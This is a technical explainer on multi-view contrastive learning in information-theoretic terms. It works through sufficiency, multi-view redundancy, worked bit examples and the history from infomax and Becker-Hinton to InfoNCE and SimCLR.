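# Multi-view contrastive learning: what shared-view objectives retain and discard, in information-theoretic terms

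## Views, encoders and the information quantities the theory uses

Multi-view contrastive learning trains neural networks to represent data without using labels. Each training example is a pair of observations of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph or a photograph and its caption. The network learns to give similar vectors to the two observations in a pair and dissimilar vectors to observations of different things. Engineers then reuse the vectors for tasks the network wasn't trained on, such as naming the animal in a photograph.

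A network that only has to match pairs must record something the two members share, but it has no evident need to record anything else. Some of what they share may be useless for the later task, and the task may need a detail that is visible in only one of them. Information theory quantifies how much information the members share, how much appears in only one, and how much of each is relevant to the task.

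### Two crops of one photograph

In an experiment from *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020), Tian, Sun and colleagues cut two 64-by-64-pixel patches from the same high-resolution photograph, the second shifted diagonally from the first. The patches are the two views, v1 and v2. Two patches from the same photograph form a positive pair, and patches from two different photographs form a negative pair. A neural network called the encoder turns v1 into a vector z1, its representation, and an encoder for v2 produces z2. A scoring function, the critic, rates how well two representations match. The training loss, InfoNCE, falls as the critic gets better at picking a view's true partner out of K candidates, and it gives a lower bound on how much information the two views share.

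Two encoders whose outputs are trained to agree in this way form a joint-embedding network. Two crops of a photograph are the same kind of input, so their encoders can share one set of weights, which makes the network a Siamese network. A photograph and a caption usually get separate encoders.

After training the encoder, Tian and colleagues froze it and trained a linear classifier on its output to recognise objects in two other image collections. This test is called a linear readout, and the label the classifier has to predict is the target variable, T. Encoder training does not use T, and the people who train an encoder often do not know which targets its users will care about.

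Such encoders are common in current systems. Maniadis Metaxas, Bulat and colleagues (2026), in *UltraViT*, describe contrastive training on massive image-text collections as the dominant way to pretrain vision encoders for models that combine images and language, though they consider its signal too coarse for that purpose and propose a replacement. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a multimodal model for science whose vision encoder was trained contrastively on about 300 million image-text pairs. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team started from the published weights of SigLIP 2, a family of encoders from Google DeepMind (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*). For text search, *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls contrastive fine-tuning the dominant recipe behind most modern sentence and retrieval embeddings.

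A theory of InfoNCE describes SigLIP 2's training only in part, because the model's developers replaced the K-way choice with a separate yes-or-no judgement on each pair and added a captioning loss. Some recent models also have no separate vision encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists frozen vision encoders for four of the five model sizes and none for the 12-billion-parameter model, which takes in image patches directly. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, extrapolate from scaling experiments that encoder-free models catch up with encoder-based ones at around 10²² floating-point operations of training, about a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. They expect parity to take considerably more compute for captions and for reading text in images.

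### Entropy, mutual information and their units

The entropy of a random variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The sum runs over all values x that X can take. With a base-2 logarithm, a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a variable with eight equally likely values has three. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

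Mutual information is the amount by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives the standard forms:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of X and Y. The last expression shows that the order of X and Y does not matter. Mutual information is never negative and equals zero only when X and Y are independent.

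Another way of writing the same quantity connects it to contrastive training:

I(v1;v2) = Σ p(v1,v2) log [ p(v1,v2) / (p(v1) p(v2)) ]

Tian and colleagues point out that positive pairs come from the joint distribution p(v1,v2) and negative pairs come from the product p(v1)p(v2), which keeps the frequency of each view but pairs them at random. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore how much more often a given combination occurs among positive pairs than among random ones. Mutual information is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over positive pairs. If the views were independent, positive and negative pairs would have the same distribution, and a network could only guess which was which.

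Conditional mutual information applies the same idea after a third variable Z has come to light:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is the information Y adds about X when Z is already known. The theory mainly uses three quantities, defined for two views, v1 and v2, and a target T. Shared information, I(v1;v2), is the mutual information between the views. Unshared target information, I(v1;T|v2), is what the first view adds about the target when the second is known. Shared irrelevant information, I(v1;v2|T), is what the views still have in common when the target is known.

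The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, which suit worked examples. The natural logarithm gives nats, which most machine-learning software reports because they make the calculus simpler. One bit is about 0.69 nats. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained a small language model to predict text that accompanies document images, and measured how much its loss rose when they shuffled the image patches. The loss rose by 0.70 nats per text token with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, almost exactly one bit, and by 0.06 nats without the encoder. These differences in loss measure what particular models extract from the arrangement of the image, which can differ from the mutual information. The gap between models with and without encoders also depends on how far training has gone. In the same study, public encoder-free models reach 0.53 to 0.76 nats, close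 to the 0.65 to 0.82 of recent models with encoders.

### What an encoder can lose

Two rules carry most of the proofs in this field. One is the chain rule, which splits the information that a pair of variables carries about a third:

I(X,Y;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

The pair carries what Y carries, plus whatever X adds for someone who has Y.

The other rule follows from the chain rule and one assumption about encoders. The encoder sees only v1, so for someone who has v1 the representation adds nothing about the target: I(z1;T|v1) = 0. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes that this holds strictly for a deterministic encoder, and also for one that adds random noise, provided the noise has nothing to do with the other variables. Now expand I(v1,z1;T) in both possible orders:

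I(v1,z1;T) = I(v1;T) + I(z1;T|v1) = I(v1;T)

I(v1,z1;T) = I(z1;T) + I(v1;T|z1)

The left-hand sides are the same, so

I(z1;T) = I(v1;T) − I(v1;T|z1) ≤ I(v1;T)

By the data processing inequality, encoding v1 as z1 can lose information about the target T but never create any. The loss is exactly I(v1;T|z1). A one-to-one transformation loses nothing, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. Mutual information therefore doesn't depend on how a representation codes its content, including whether a linear classifier could read it.

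The inequality has practical consequences when the encoder's weights stay fixed. For *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 models by pairing 70 vision encoders with three language models, and trained everything except the encoders. If a frozen encoder drops a detail of an image, the language model can guess the detail from general knowledge but cannot recover it from the image. The Qwen team started from the SigLIP 2 weights and kept training the encoder. Such further training can restore some of what contrastive training left out.

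The same derivation works with v2 in place of T and leads to the central definition. A representation z1 is sufficient if it keeps all the information v1 carries about v2. Tian and colleagues write this condition as I(z1;v2) = I(v1;v2). Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, write it as I(v1;v2|z1) = 0 and prove that the two versions are equivalent, which also follows from the last formula above. No real network meets the condition exactly. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) therefore uses a graded version, in which an encoder falls short of sufficiency by at most ε if its contrastive loss is within ε of the lowest value any scoring function could reach.

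Sufficiency sets a minimum on how much information a representation keeps about v1, but no maximum, so an encoder that copies v1 unchanged is sufficient. The minimal sufficient representation is the one with the smallest I(z1;v1), and it keeps only what is needed to predict the other view. Much of the theory assumes that representations are minimal sufficient, but ordinary contrastive training does not guarantee this, because the InfoNCE loss does not penalise an encoder for keeping extra information.

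"Sufficient" here means sufficient for v2. The ideal representation for a later task would be a minimal one that is sufficient for T, which is how Tian and colleagues define a task's optimal representation. Whether it coincides with the minimal sufficient representation for v2 depends on how the information is distributed across the views.

### An example in bits

Suppose a photograph has six independent parts, each made of fair coin flips. The two crops and the later task involve them as follows.

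| Part | Bits | In v1 | In v2 | In T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, the class of the animal | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| B, the background | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| U, a tag visible only in the first crop | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| N1, noise in the first crop | 4 | yes | no | no |
| N2, noise in the second crop | 4 | no | yes | no |

The sixth part would be anything outside both crops, and it plays no role. So v1 = (C,B,U,N1), v2 = (C,B,N2) and T = (C,U): the task is to name one of four animals and to say whether it wears a tag. Because the parts are independent, entropies simply add up. The first view has 10 bits, the second has 9, and the two together have 14, since C and B count once. Then:

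- Shared information: I(v1;v2) = 10 + 9 − 14 = 5 bits, which are C and B.
- Target information in the first view: I(v1;T) = 3 bits, which is all of T.
- Unshared target information: I(v1;T|v2) = 1 bit. Someone who has v2 knows the class and lacks only the tag.
- Shared irrelevant information: I(v1;v2|T) = 3 bits. For someone who knows the class and the tag, the views still have the background in common.

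The minimal sufficient representation of v1 is (C,B). Any sufficient z1 carries 5 bits about v2, and since it gets them all through v1, it must carry at least 5 bits about v1 by the data processing inequality. The pair (C,B) carries 5 bits about each view, so it is sufficient and no sufficient representation is smaller. The noise N2 is independent of v1, so the 5 bits that z1 carries about v2 must all be about C and B, and they determine both. If z1 carries only 5 bits about v1 in total, it carries no information about U or N1, so any deterministic encoder that reaches the minimum must output (C,B) up to relabelling.

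Other encoders are possible, and they compare like this (all amounts in bits):

| Representation z1 | I(z1;v1) | I(z1;v2) | Sufficient for v2? | I(z1;T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 itself | 10 | 5 | yes | 3 |
| (C,B,U) | 6 | 5 | yes | 3 |
| (C,B) | 5 | 5 | yes, minimal | 2 |
| (C,U) | 3 | 2 | no | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | no | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | no | 2 |

The best representation for the task is (C,U), but it is not sufficient for v2. The minimal sufficient representation lacks the tag and includes three bits of background that (C,U) leaves out. The background alone carries more information about the other view than the class alone does (3 bits against 2), although it is useless for the task. A shared factor of this kind is a shortcut if the network learns it easily and then learns nothing further.

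Federici and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by making an assumption. They call v1 redundant with respect to v2 when I(v1;T|v2) = 0, meaning that the first view adds no information about the target to what the second provides. The assumption that this quantity is zero or small is called multi-view redundancy. Under it, everything in v1 that v2 does not reveal is superfluous, and an encoder can safely drop it. In the example, that would be five bits, made up of the four noise bits in N1 and the tag U, which is not noise.

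Without some such assumption, an encoder cannot safely discard any information about its input. Federici and colleagues prove that if one representation carries less information about an input than another does, there is always some label that the more informative one predicts and the less informative one does not predict at all. If T in the example were N1, say because the "noise" was a sensor fault that a technician wanted to detect, (C,B) would be useless for predicting T, and v1 would hold all four bits of it.

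### Where information diagrams mislead

Many papers draw these quantities as overlapping circles, one for each variable, with areas standing for bits. For two variables the picture is accurate: the overlap is I(X;Y). For three it needs a value for the region in the middle, where all the circles meet. With the sign convention of Federici and colleagues, that value is

I(v1;v2;T) = I(v1;v2) − I(v1;v2|T)

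In the example it is 5 − 3 = 2 bits, which are the class. The other six regions are also zero or more, and all seven add up to 14 bits, so the diagram is reliable here.

Now let v1 and v2 be independent fair bits, and let T be their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The views share nothing, so I(v1;v2) = 0. Once T is known, however, either view determines the other, so I(v1;v2|T) = 1. The middle region therefore has an area of −1 bit, which cannot be drawn. The areas still add up correctly. The three regions where exactly two circles overlap have one bit each and the outer regions have none, so the total is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. *Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (2024) confirms this total for the same system.

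The problem is old. *What can (partition) logic contribute to information theory?* (2016) credits the information theorist Robert Fano with noticing the negative values, and doubts that the three-circle picture can be "anything more than a mnemonic for a formula". *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* cites the physicist David MacKay's warning against using such diagrams for more than two variables, and gives as reasons that areas can be negative and that there is no clear notion of what the elements of the sets are. The sign convention also varies between papers. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) subtracts in the opposite order, so XOR gets +1 and a negative value indicates redundancy.

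*Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) gives a workable rule that equalities read off a diagram always hold, while inequalities hold only if every region is non-negative. For instance, XOR shows that I(v1;v2|T) can exceed I(v1;v2), even though the diagram draws the first as part of the second. The middle region can also be zero when all three variables share information. Suppose v1 = (S,A), v2 = (S,D) and T = (S, A XOR D), where S, A and D are independent fair bits. Then I(v1;v2) and I(v1;v2|T) both equal 1 bit, and their difference, the middle region, is zero because the positive bit from S cancels the negative bit from XOR.

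Unshared target information, I(v1;T|v2), is therefore not always available from v1 alone. In the tag example, it is 1 bit that v1 contains and a good encoder of v1 could pass on. In the plain XOR case, it is also 1 bit, but recovering T requires both views. Since v1 alone carries no information about T, no encoder of v1 could make a classifier on z1 better than chance.

In a diagram of a view v1, its representation z1 and a third variable T, the middle region cannot be negative, because I(z1;T|v1) = 0 makes it equal to I(z1;T). This is not guaranteed for a diagram of v1, v2 and T.

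## Agreement between two views before deep contrastive learning, 1988 to 2008

Researchers began training networks to maximise mutual information in the late 1980s, at first with a single view. Ralph Linsker of IBM wanted to explain how cells in the early visual system could come to detect contrast and edges without a teacher. Linsker, in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* (1988), proposed that each layer of a network should develop connections that make its output M convey as much information as possible about its input L. This is the infomax principle, and it maximises

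R = I(L;M) = H(L) − H(L|M) = H(M) − H(M|L)

The network cannot change H(L), the entropy of its input, so maximising R means minimising the uncertainty about the input that remains once the output is known. The last expression suggests doing this by using all the output values about equally often and mapping each input to its output as reliably as possible.

A layer that copied its input would satisfy infomax perfectly, so the principle selects features only when something prevents copying. Linsker assumed noise in the processing and limits on the connections and on what each cell can compute. Under those conditions, the layer keeps the features that vary most relative to the noise. In one of Linsker's models, the inputs are blurred disks of activity whose positions vary widely, while noise obscures their other details, and infomax leads the output layer to encode position. For a single linear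 cell, the principle leads to something close to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

However, variation is a poor indicator of usefulness. In the earlier photograph example, an encoder limited to five of the first view's ten bits would satisfy infomax equally well with any five, including the four noise bits plus the tag.

### Finding depth in random dots

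In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used two views instead of one. They trained small networks, or modules, on different parts of the same scene to produce outputs that agreed. They reasoned that separate parts of the sensory input often have a common cause, so one module's output could act as the teaching signal for the other.

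A random-dot stereogram is a pair of dot patterns, one for each eye. The dots in one pattern are shifted slightly sideways relative to the other, and the size of this shift, called the disparity, depends on the depth of the surface at that point. Each module's view was a patch of the left image together with the corresponding patch of the right image. The neighbouring module's view was the adjacent pair of patches.

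The obvious training loss is the squared difference between the two outputs, da and db. As Becker and Hinton, in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explain, this usually fails because both modules learn to output the same constant, which agrees perfectly and carries no information. The outputs need to agree closely relative to how much they vary from one input to the next. The objective for a single number per module is

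I = ½ log [ V(da + db) / V(da − db) ]

where V is the variance over the training examples. If each output is the same Gaussian signal plus its own independent Gaussian noise, I is the mutual information between the signal and the average of the two outputs. Suppose the signal has 1.5 times the variance of the noise. The sum then has four times the variance of the difference, so I is ½ log₂ 4, or one bit. The mutual information between the two outputs themselves is smaller, about 0.32 bits, but both quantities rise as the noise shrinks.

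The modules learned to output depth without being given depth as a target. Because the dots were random, disparity was the only property that stayed coherent from one patch to the next. In a larger version, each module's output was trained to agree with a weighted sum of the outputs of four neighbours, two on each side. On surfaces with cubic curves, the network learned the weights −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131. The optimal weights for noise-free depths are −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167.

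Becker and Hinton contrasted their method with Linsker's on this point, writing "we ignore information in the input that is not coherent across space". In the photograph example, a five-bit encoder trained to maximize its information about the second crop would have to encode the class and the background, which form the minimal sufficient representation.

The two modules learned to extract depth only because their patches had nothing else in common. cybertronai's *Random-dot stereograms (Imax)*, an undated reproduction in code with one-dimensional images, gives the two modules independent dots. When its developers let the patches share some dots near their boundary, the modules could agree on those dots without extracting disparity. Even with independent dots, agreement did not determine which function of disparity the modules would compute. Of five training runs, the one with the highest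 objective, 1.41 nats, mainly tracked the size of the disparity and lost its sign, so it could not distinguish near from far.

The Gaussian formula is also an unreliable measure of shared information. In cybertronai's *predictable-stereo*, two views share a single hidden bit, worth 0.69 nats, yet the formula typically gives 7.6. The outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the code adds 10⁻⁶ to both variances to avoid dividing by zero. The formula therefore gives ½ ln(4 × 10⁶), or 7.6 nats, when the two outputs always agree on +1 or −1, and a smaller constant would have allowed a higher value. When the pairs were shuffled so that the views shared nothing, the formula still gave between 5.2 and 5.8 nats on the training data, while recovery of the hidden bit stayed at chance. The InfoNCE bound does not assume Gaussian signals.

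In *Learning Curves for Mutual Information Maximization*, Urbanczik showed that, for a generic model of the data, the method identifies the shared structure when given enough examples. However, the learning curves calculated for simple perceptron-like networks show that convergence can be rather slow.

### Different pairs, different shared factors

Zemel and Hinton, in *Discovering Viewpoint-Invariant Relationships That Characterize Objects*, extended the objective to vectors. Each half of their network received one end of a simple two-dimensional object and produced four numbers, a and b:

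I(a;b) = ½ log ( |Σ(a+b)| / |Σ(a−b)| )

Here |Σ| is the determinant of a covariance matrix. It falls to zero if one component is a linear combination of the others, so maximising the numerator discourages the four components from duplicating one another. After training, the two halves of the network shared about 7 bits of information, a recoding of the object's position, orientation and size.

The network learned nothing about object identity because every training image showed the same object. A factor that never changes has zero entropy and cannot contribute to mutual information. To separate two letter shapes, Zemel and Hinton trained two competing modules, first on images already sorted by shape and then on an unsorted mixture with 500 images of each letter. One module initially won 297 images of one letter and 206 of the other. By the end, it won 498 of the first and none of the second.

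In *Learning to categorize objects using temporal coherence*, Becker obtained categories by pairing inputs from consecutive moments instead. An object's appearance changes as it moves, but successive inputs usually show the same object, so its identity is part of what they share. The network learned to classify several patterns without labels, even though the sequences sometimes jumped from one object to another.

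### The Siamese network

Many contrastive image encoders use an architecture that came from a project with labelled data. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) designed a network to check signatures written on a pen tablet against a record small enough for the magnetic strip of a credit card. Its two identical halves each turned one signature into a feature vector, and the network compared the vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. The target cosine was 1 for two genuine signatures by the same person and −0.9 or −1 if one was a forgery. Baldi and Chauvin had independently proposed a similar design for fingerprints.

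Training adjusted all the weights but kept the two halves identical. With shared weights, the same signature always produces the same vector, whichever half it enters. The network has half as many weights to learn, and both signatures in a pair help to train them. After training, one half is enough, because the bank can store a customer's vectors and compare a new one with them later. Separate networks could agree during training and still encode the same input differently, so vectors from different networks would be comparable, but vectors from the same network might not match in the same way.

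The forgeries in the training data prevented the constant output that troubled Becker and Hinton. Weight sharing makes that output even easier to produce, since the two networks are identical. Of the roughly 7,701 training pairs, half were genuine, 40% combined a genuine signature with a deliberate forgery, and 10% combined one with another person's signature. A deliberate forgery often copies the shape well, so a network that recorded only shape would fail on it. The inputs therefore included features such as the pen's speed and its path while off the tablet.

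Bromley and colleagues' best network accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures at a threshold that detected 80% of forgeries. In a more compact version, they found that half of the 76 output dimensions could be removed without loss of performance. They trained the network with labels that specified which differences mattered. Becker and Hinton's modules learned without labels, and whether what they learned would be useful depended on how the views related to the later task.

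### Two assumptions about views and targets

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, classified web pages from two views, the words on the page and the words in hyperlinks that point to it. Co-training first trains one classifier per view on a small set of labelled pages. Each classifier then labels new pages for the other to learn from.

Their theoretical analysis takes the two views to be independent given the label:

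I(v1;v2|T) = 0

If the two views are independent given the true label, one classifier can learn from the other's labels despite their errors. Suppose a rough classifier that uses link words is right more often than not. Once the true label is known, its mistakes are unrelated to the words on the page, so the page classifier receives labels with random errors, which it can average out given enough pages. Blum and Mitchell proved that, under this assumption, a weak initial classifier and unlabelled pairs are enough to learn any class of rules that is learnable despite random label noise. If chemistry courses confuse the link classifier, and their pages also have a distinctive vocabulary, the errors are no longer random and the page classifier may learn them.

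Conditional independence rules out all shared irrelevant information. The views can have something in common only through the label, so by the data processing inequality

I(v1;v2) ≤ I(v1;T) ≤ H(T)

With a yes-or-no label, the views may share at most one bit of information. Two web texts about the same course normally share far more, such as its subject and lecturer. Two crops of a photograph share lighting, colours and background.

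Blum and Mitchell also assumed that either view would be sufficient for learning, given enough labelled data. In its exact form, where each view determines the label, this makes the unshared target information zero. Karthik Sridharan and Sham Kakade (2008), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, built their theory on this second idea and relaxed it:

I(v1;T|v2) ≤ ε and I(v2;T|v1) ≤ ε

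This assumption is multi-view redundancy with a small tolerance ε, which Federici and colleagues later set to zero. Under it, a detail that only one view contains, such as the tag, can add little information about the target. It also excludes targets like XOR that can be predicted only by combining the views. It doesn't limit how much other information the views share.

Neither assumption implies the other, as variations on the photograph example show (amounts in bits):

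| Views and task | I(v1;v2\|T) | I(v1;T\|v2) | Assumption that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: name the class and report the tag | 3 | 1 | neither |
| Same crops, name the class only | 3 | 0 | redundancy |
| Crops without background, class and tag | 0 | 1 | conditional independence |
| Crops without background, class only | 0 | 0 | both |

Redundancy is the weaker assumption in practice because it can hold even when views share backgrounds, topics and styles, as real views nearly always do, and because it allows a small violation. It still depends on the task, as the first two rows show, so someone training an encoder without a target task cannot check it.

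### What redundancy guarantees

Sridharan and Kakade proved that, for bounded losses, the best predictor that uses one view is nearly as good as the best predictor that uses both, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to √ε. The reason is short. Let p be the distribution of T given both views, and q its distribution given v1 alone. I(v2;T|v1) is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence D = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far q is from p. By Pinsker's inequality, switching from p to q changes the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1 by at most √(D/2), with D in nats. The best one-view predictor minimises the expected loss under q, so under q it does at least as well as the two-view predictor. Averaging over the views gives

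extra loss from using v1 alone ≤ √(ε/2)

Because the bound scales with the square root of ε, it guarantees a small loss of accuracy only when ε is very small. With ε = 0.02 nats, using only one view could lower accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. To guarantee a loss of at most one point, ε has to be no more than 0.0002 nats.

If the best predictor from each view is close to the best joint predictor, the two single-view predictors must also be close to each other. For squared error and a target between 0 and 1, the same inequality limits their average squared disagreement to 2ε. Measuring this disagreement requires no labels. Sridharan and Kakade used this to show how unlabelled pairs reduce the need for labelled ones. A learner can use the unlabelled pairs to rule out candidate predictors that disagree too much, and then needs labels only to choose among the rest.

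Agreement is necessary for a good pair of predictors but not sufficient. Two predictors also agree perfectly if both always output the same constant, or if both predict only the background that the views share. The more irrelevant information the views share, the more of these useless pairs there are, and labels are needed to rule them out. Co-training makes the stronger assumption that the views are independent given the label. This removes most of the problem, because two predictors can then agree perfectly only on something the label determines.

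Canonical correlation analysis, a much older statistical method, is the linear case. It finds a weighted sum of the features in v1 and another in v2 that correlate as strongly as possible, then further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For two outputs with equal variance and correlation ρ, Becker and Hinton's objective becomes ½ log[(1+ρ)/(1−ρ)], so maximizing it with linear modules gives the first pair. Sridharan and Kakade showed that, under the redundancy assumption, keeping only the strongly correlated directions loses little accuracy for linear predictors with suitable convex losses. A direction in v1 that v2 cannot predict can help predict the target only by adding information that v2 lacks, and the assumption keeps that contribution small. The bounds published from 2020 onwards apply the same reasoning to neural network representations.

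## Mutual information as a training objective for paired encoders, from 2018

Becker and Hinton's objective relied on Gaussian signals. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE, which needs only samples of positive and negative pairs. The name comes from noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that fits a model by having it distinguish data from noise.

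### One training step

SimCLR, an image method from Google, has one of the simplest versions of the procedure. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, repeat these steps:

1. Draw a batch of N images.
2. Make two views of each image by cropping it at random, resizing the crop, distorting its colours and blurring it. This gives 2N views.
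3. Pass every view through the encoder and then through a small extra network, the projection head, to get a vector z.
4. Score every pair of vectors. The score f is the cosine of the angle between them, divided by a constant τ called the temperature.
5. For each view, turn its scores with the other 2N−1 views into probabilities, and take minus the logarithm of the probability that falls on the true partner. This is the cross-entropy loss.
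6. Average the loss over all 2N views and adjust the weights of the encoder and the head to lower it.

For a view v1 with candidates w1, …, wK, of which wd is the true partner, the loss is the average of

−log [ exp f(v1,wd) / Σj exp f(v1,wj) ]

The other images in the batch supply the negative pairs. With N = 4,096 images, each view has 8,191 candidate partners. A low temperature magnifies differences between scores, so the negatives that most resemble the true partner influence the weights most.

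The network can sometimes identify a view's partner using batch statistics rather than the image's content. Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, rescales activations by their mean and variance over the batch. In large runs, each device usually computes these statistics from its own share of the images. Both members of a positive pair are on the same device, so the statistics leak information about which views belong together. Chen and colleagues prevented this by computing the mean and variance across all devices.

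### Why the loss bounds mutual information

The proof needs little more than the chain rule. Put the true partner at a random position d among the K candidates, and draw the others independently from p(v2). Before anyone looks at the views, the uncertainty about d is log K. Write W for the whole list of candidates. The critic's probabilities are a guess at the distribution of d given v1 and W, and the average cross-entropy of a guess is never below the uncertainty that really remains:

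loss ≥ H(d|v1,W) = log K − I(d;v1,W)

The candidates alone reveal nothing about d, because without v1 the true partner looks like any other draw from p(v2). By the chain rule, I(d;v1,W) therefore equals I(d;v1|W), and by the chain rule again

I(d;v1|W) ≤ I(W,d;v1) = I(v1;v2)

The equality holds because W and d together identify v2, and the remaining candidates have nothing to do with v1. Combining the two lines gives

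I(v1;v2) ≥ log K − loss

If the critic takes only z1 and z2 as input, the same inequality holds with I(z1;z2) on the left, and I(z1;z2) is at most I(v1;v2) by the data processing inequality. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) points out the practical benefit of estimating mutual information between short vectors instead of raw images. The original derivation by van den Oord and colleagues relied on an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues published the first exact proof, which starts from another lower bound, in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019).

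The loss reaches its minimum when the critic assigns the correct probability to every position. Van den Oord and colleagues show that this requires exp f(v1,v2) to be proportional to

p(v2|v1) / p(v2) = p(v1,v2) / (p(v1) p(v2))

This is the ratio inside the logarithm in the definition of mutual information. The best critic does not depend on K and equals the logarithm of this ratio plus any function of v1. The added function cancels because it is the same for every candidate.

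The bound, log K − loss, cannot exceed log K because the loss cannot be negative. This holds however much information the views share, since identifying one of K possible answers gives at most log K of information. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) says that natural images likely share more than that. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) calls the resulting problem with small batches the "log-K curse".

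### The cap in the bit example

In the earlier photograph example, the two crops share the class and the background, which together have 32 equally likely combinations, or 5 bits. With K = 16, the bound cannot exceed 4 bits, so it falls at least 1 bit short of the true value.

It also falls short of the cap. The best critic assigns a ratio of 32 to every candidate with the right class and background and 0 to the rest. If M of the 15 negatives match by accident, the critic can only spread its probability evenly over M + 1 candidates, and the loss is log₂(M + 1). Each negative matches with probability 1/32. There is no accidental match in 62% of cases, one in 30% and more than one in the remaining 8%, so the average loss is about 0.43 bits and the bound is 4 − 0.43 = 3.57 bits. A larger K brings it closer to 5:

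| Candidates K | Cap, log₂ K (bits) | Bound with a perfect encoder and critic (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.57 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.60 |
| 256 | 8 | 4.91 |

An encoder can learn all five bits even when the cap is far lower. With K = 2, it still has to record both the class and the background to reach the lowest possible loss, but the reduction in loss from doing so is much smaller. For an encoder that already records the background, adding the class lowers the loss by 0.94 bits when K = 16 and by only 0.09 bits when K = 2.

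Chen and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They varied the batch size from 256 to 8,192 images and found that large batches had a clear advantage in short training runs, but the gap shrank or disappeared with longer training. If the cap limited what the encoder could learn, longer training would not have closed the gap.

For SimCLR with 4,096 images, the cap would be about 13 bits, but the proof does not strictly cover SimCLR. It assumes independent negatives, and SimCLR's negatives come in pairs from the same image. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information and proposes a small modification that makes the estimates accurate.

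### Four methods, four kinds of view

Four methods from 2018 to 2020 share this general approach and differ mainly in what they pair and how they score it.

| Method | Views | Encoders | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive predictive coding | The past of a sequence and a later moment | One for single moments, plus a network that summarises the past | Weighted dot product, with separate weights for each distance into the future |
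| Deep InfoMax | A whole image and each of its local regions | Two depths of one network | A small neural network |
| Contrastive multiview coding | The brightness and the colour channels of one image | Separate | Cosine divided by a temperature |
| SimCLR | Two random distortions of one image | Shared | Cosine divided by a temperature, after a projection head |

In contrastive predictive coding, the distance between the views determines what they share. Van den Oord and colleagues trained it on speech in steps of 10 milliseconds and used a linear classifier to recognise 41 speech sounds. When the network had to predict only two steps ahead, accuracy was 28.5%, barely above the 27.6% of an untrained network. With twelve steps it was 64.6%. Neighbouring moments of a sound wave share many local details, which a network can match without recognising speech sounds. Views further apart share less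 information, and a larger part of it changes slowly. Speaker identity changes more slowly than speech sounds, and a linear classifier on the same representation identified 251 speakers with 97.4% accuracy. A classifier with a hidden layer raised accuracy on speech sounds to 72.5%, so the representation held information that the linear classifier missed.

Deep InfoMax started from Linsker's goal of keeping information about the input. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, observed that an encoder with limited capacity can meet this goal by recording pixel noise. They therefore maximised the average mutual information between one summary vector and each local region of the image. This average favours properties visible throughout the image, because encoding them raises the term for every region, while encoding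 noise in one region raises only that region's term. InfoNCE often gave better results on later tasks than a loss based on yes-or-no judgements, but it needed many negatives, and the yes-or-no loss did better with few. A follow-up, *Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (2019), took the summary vector and the local regions from independently distorted copies of the image, which made the method more like the later SimCLR.

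*Contrastive Multiview Coding* (Tian, Krishnan and Isola, 2019) is based on the idea that important properties show up in many senses. We can see, hear and feel a dog, while the position of the camera hardly affects the sound. The paper applies this idea to channels of an image, such as brightness, colour and depth. Later tasks could use the representation of either view or join the two.

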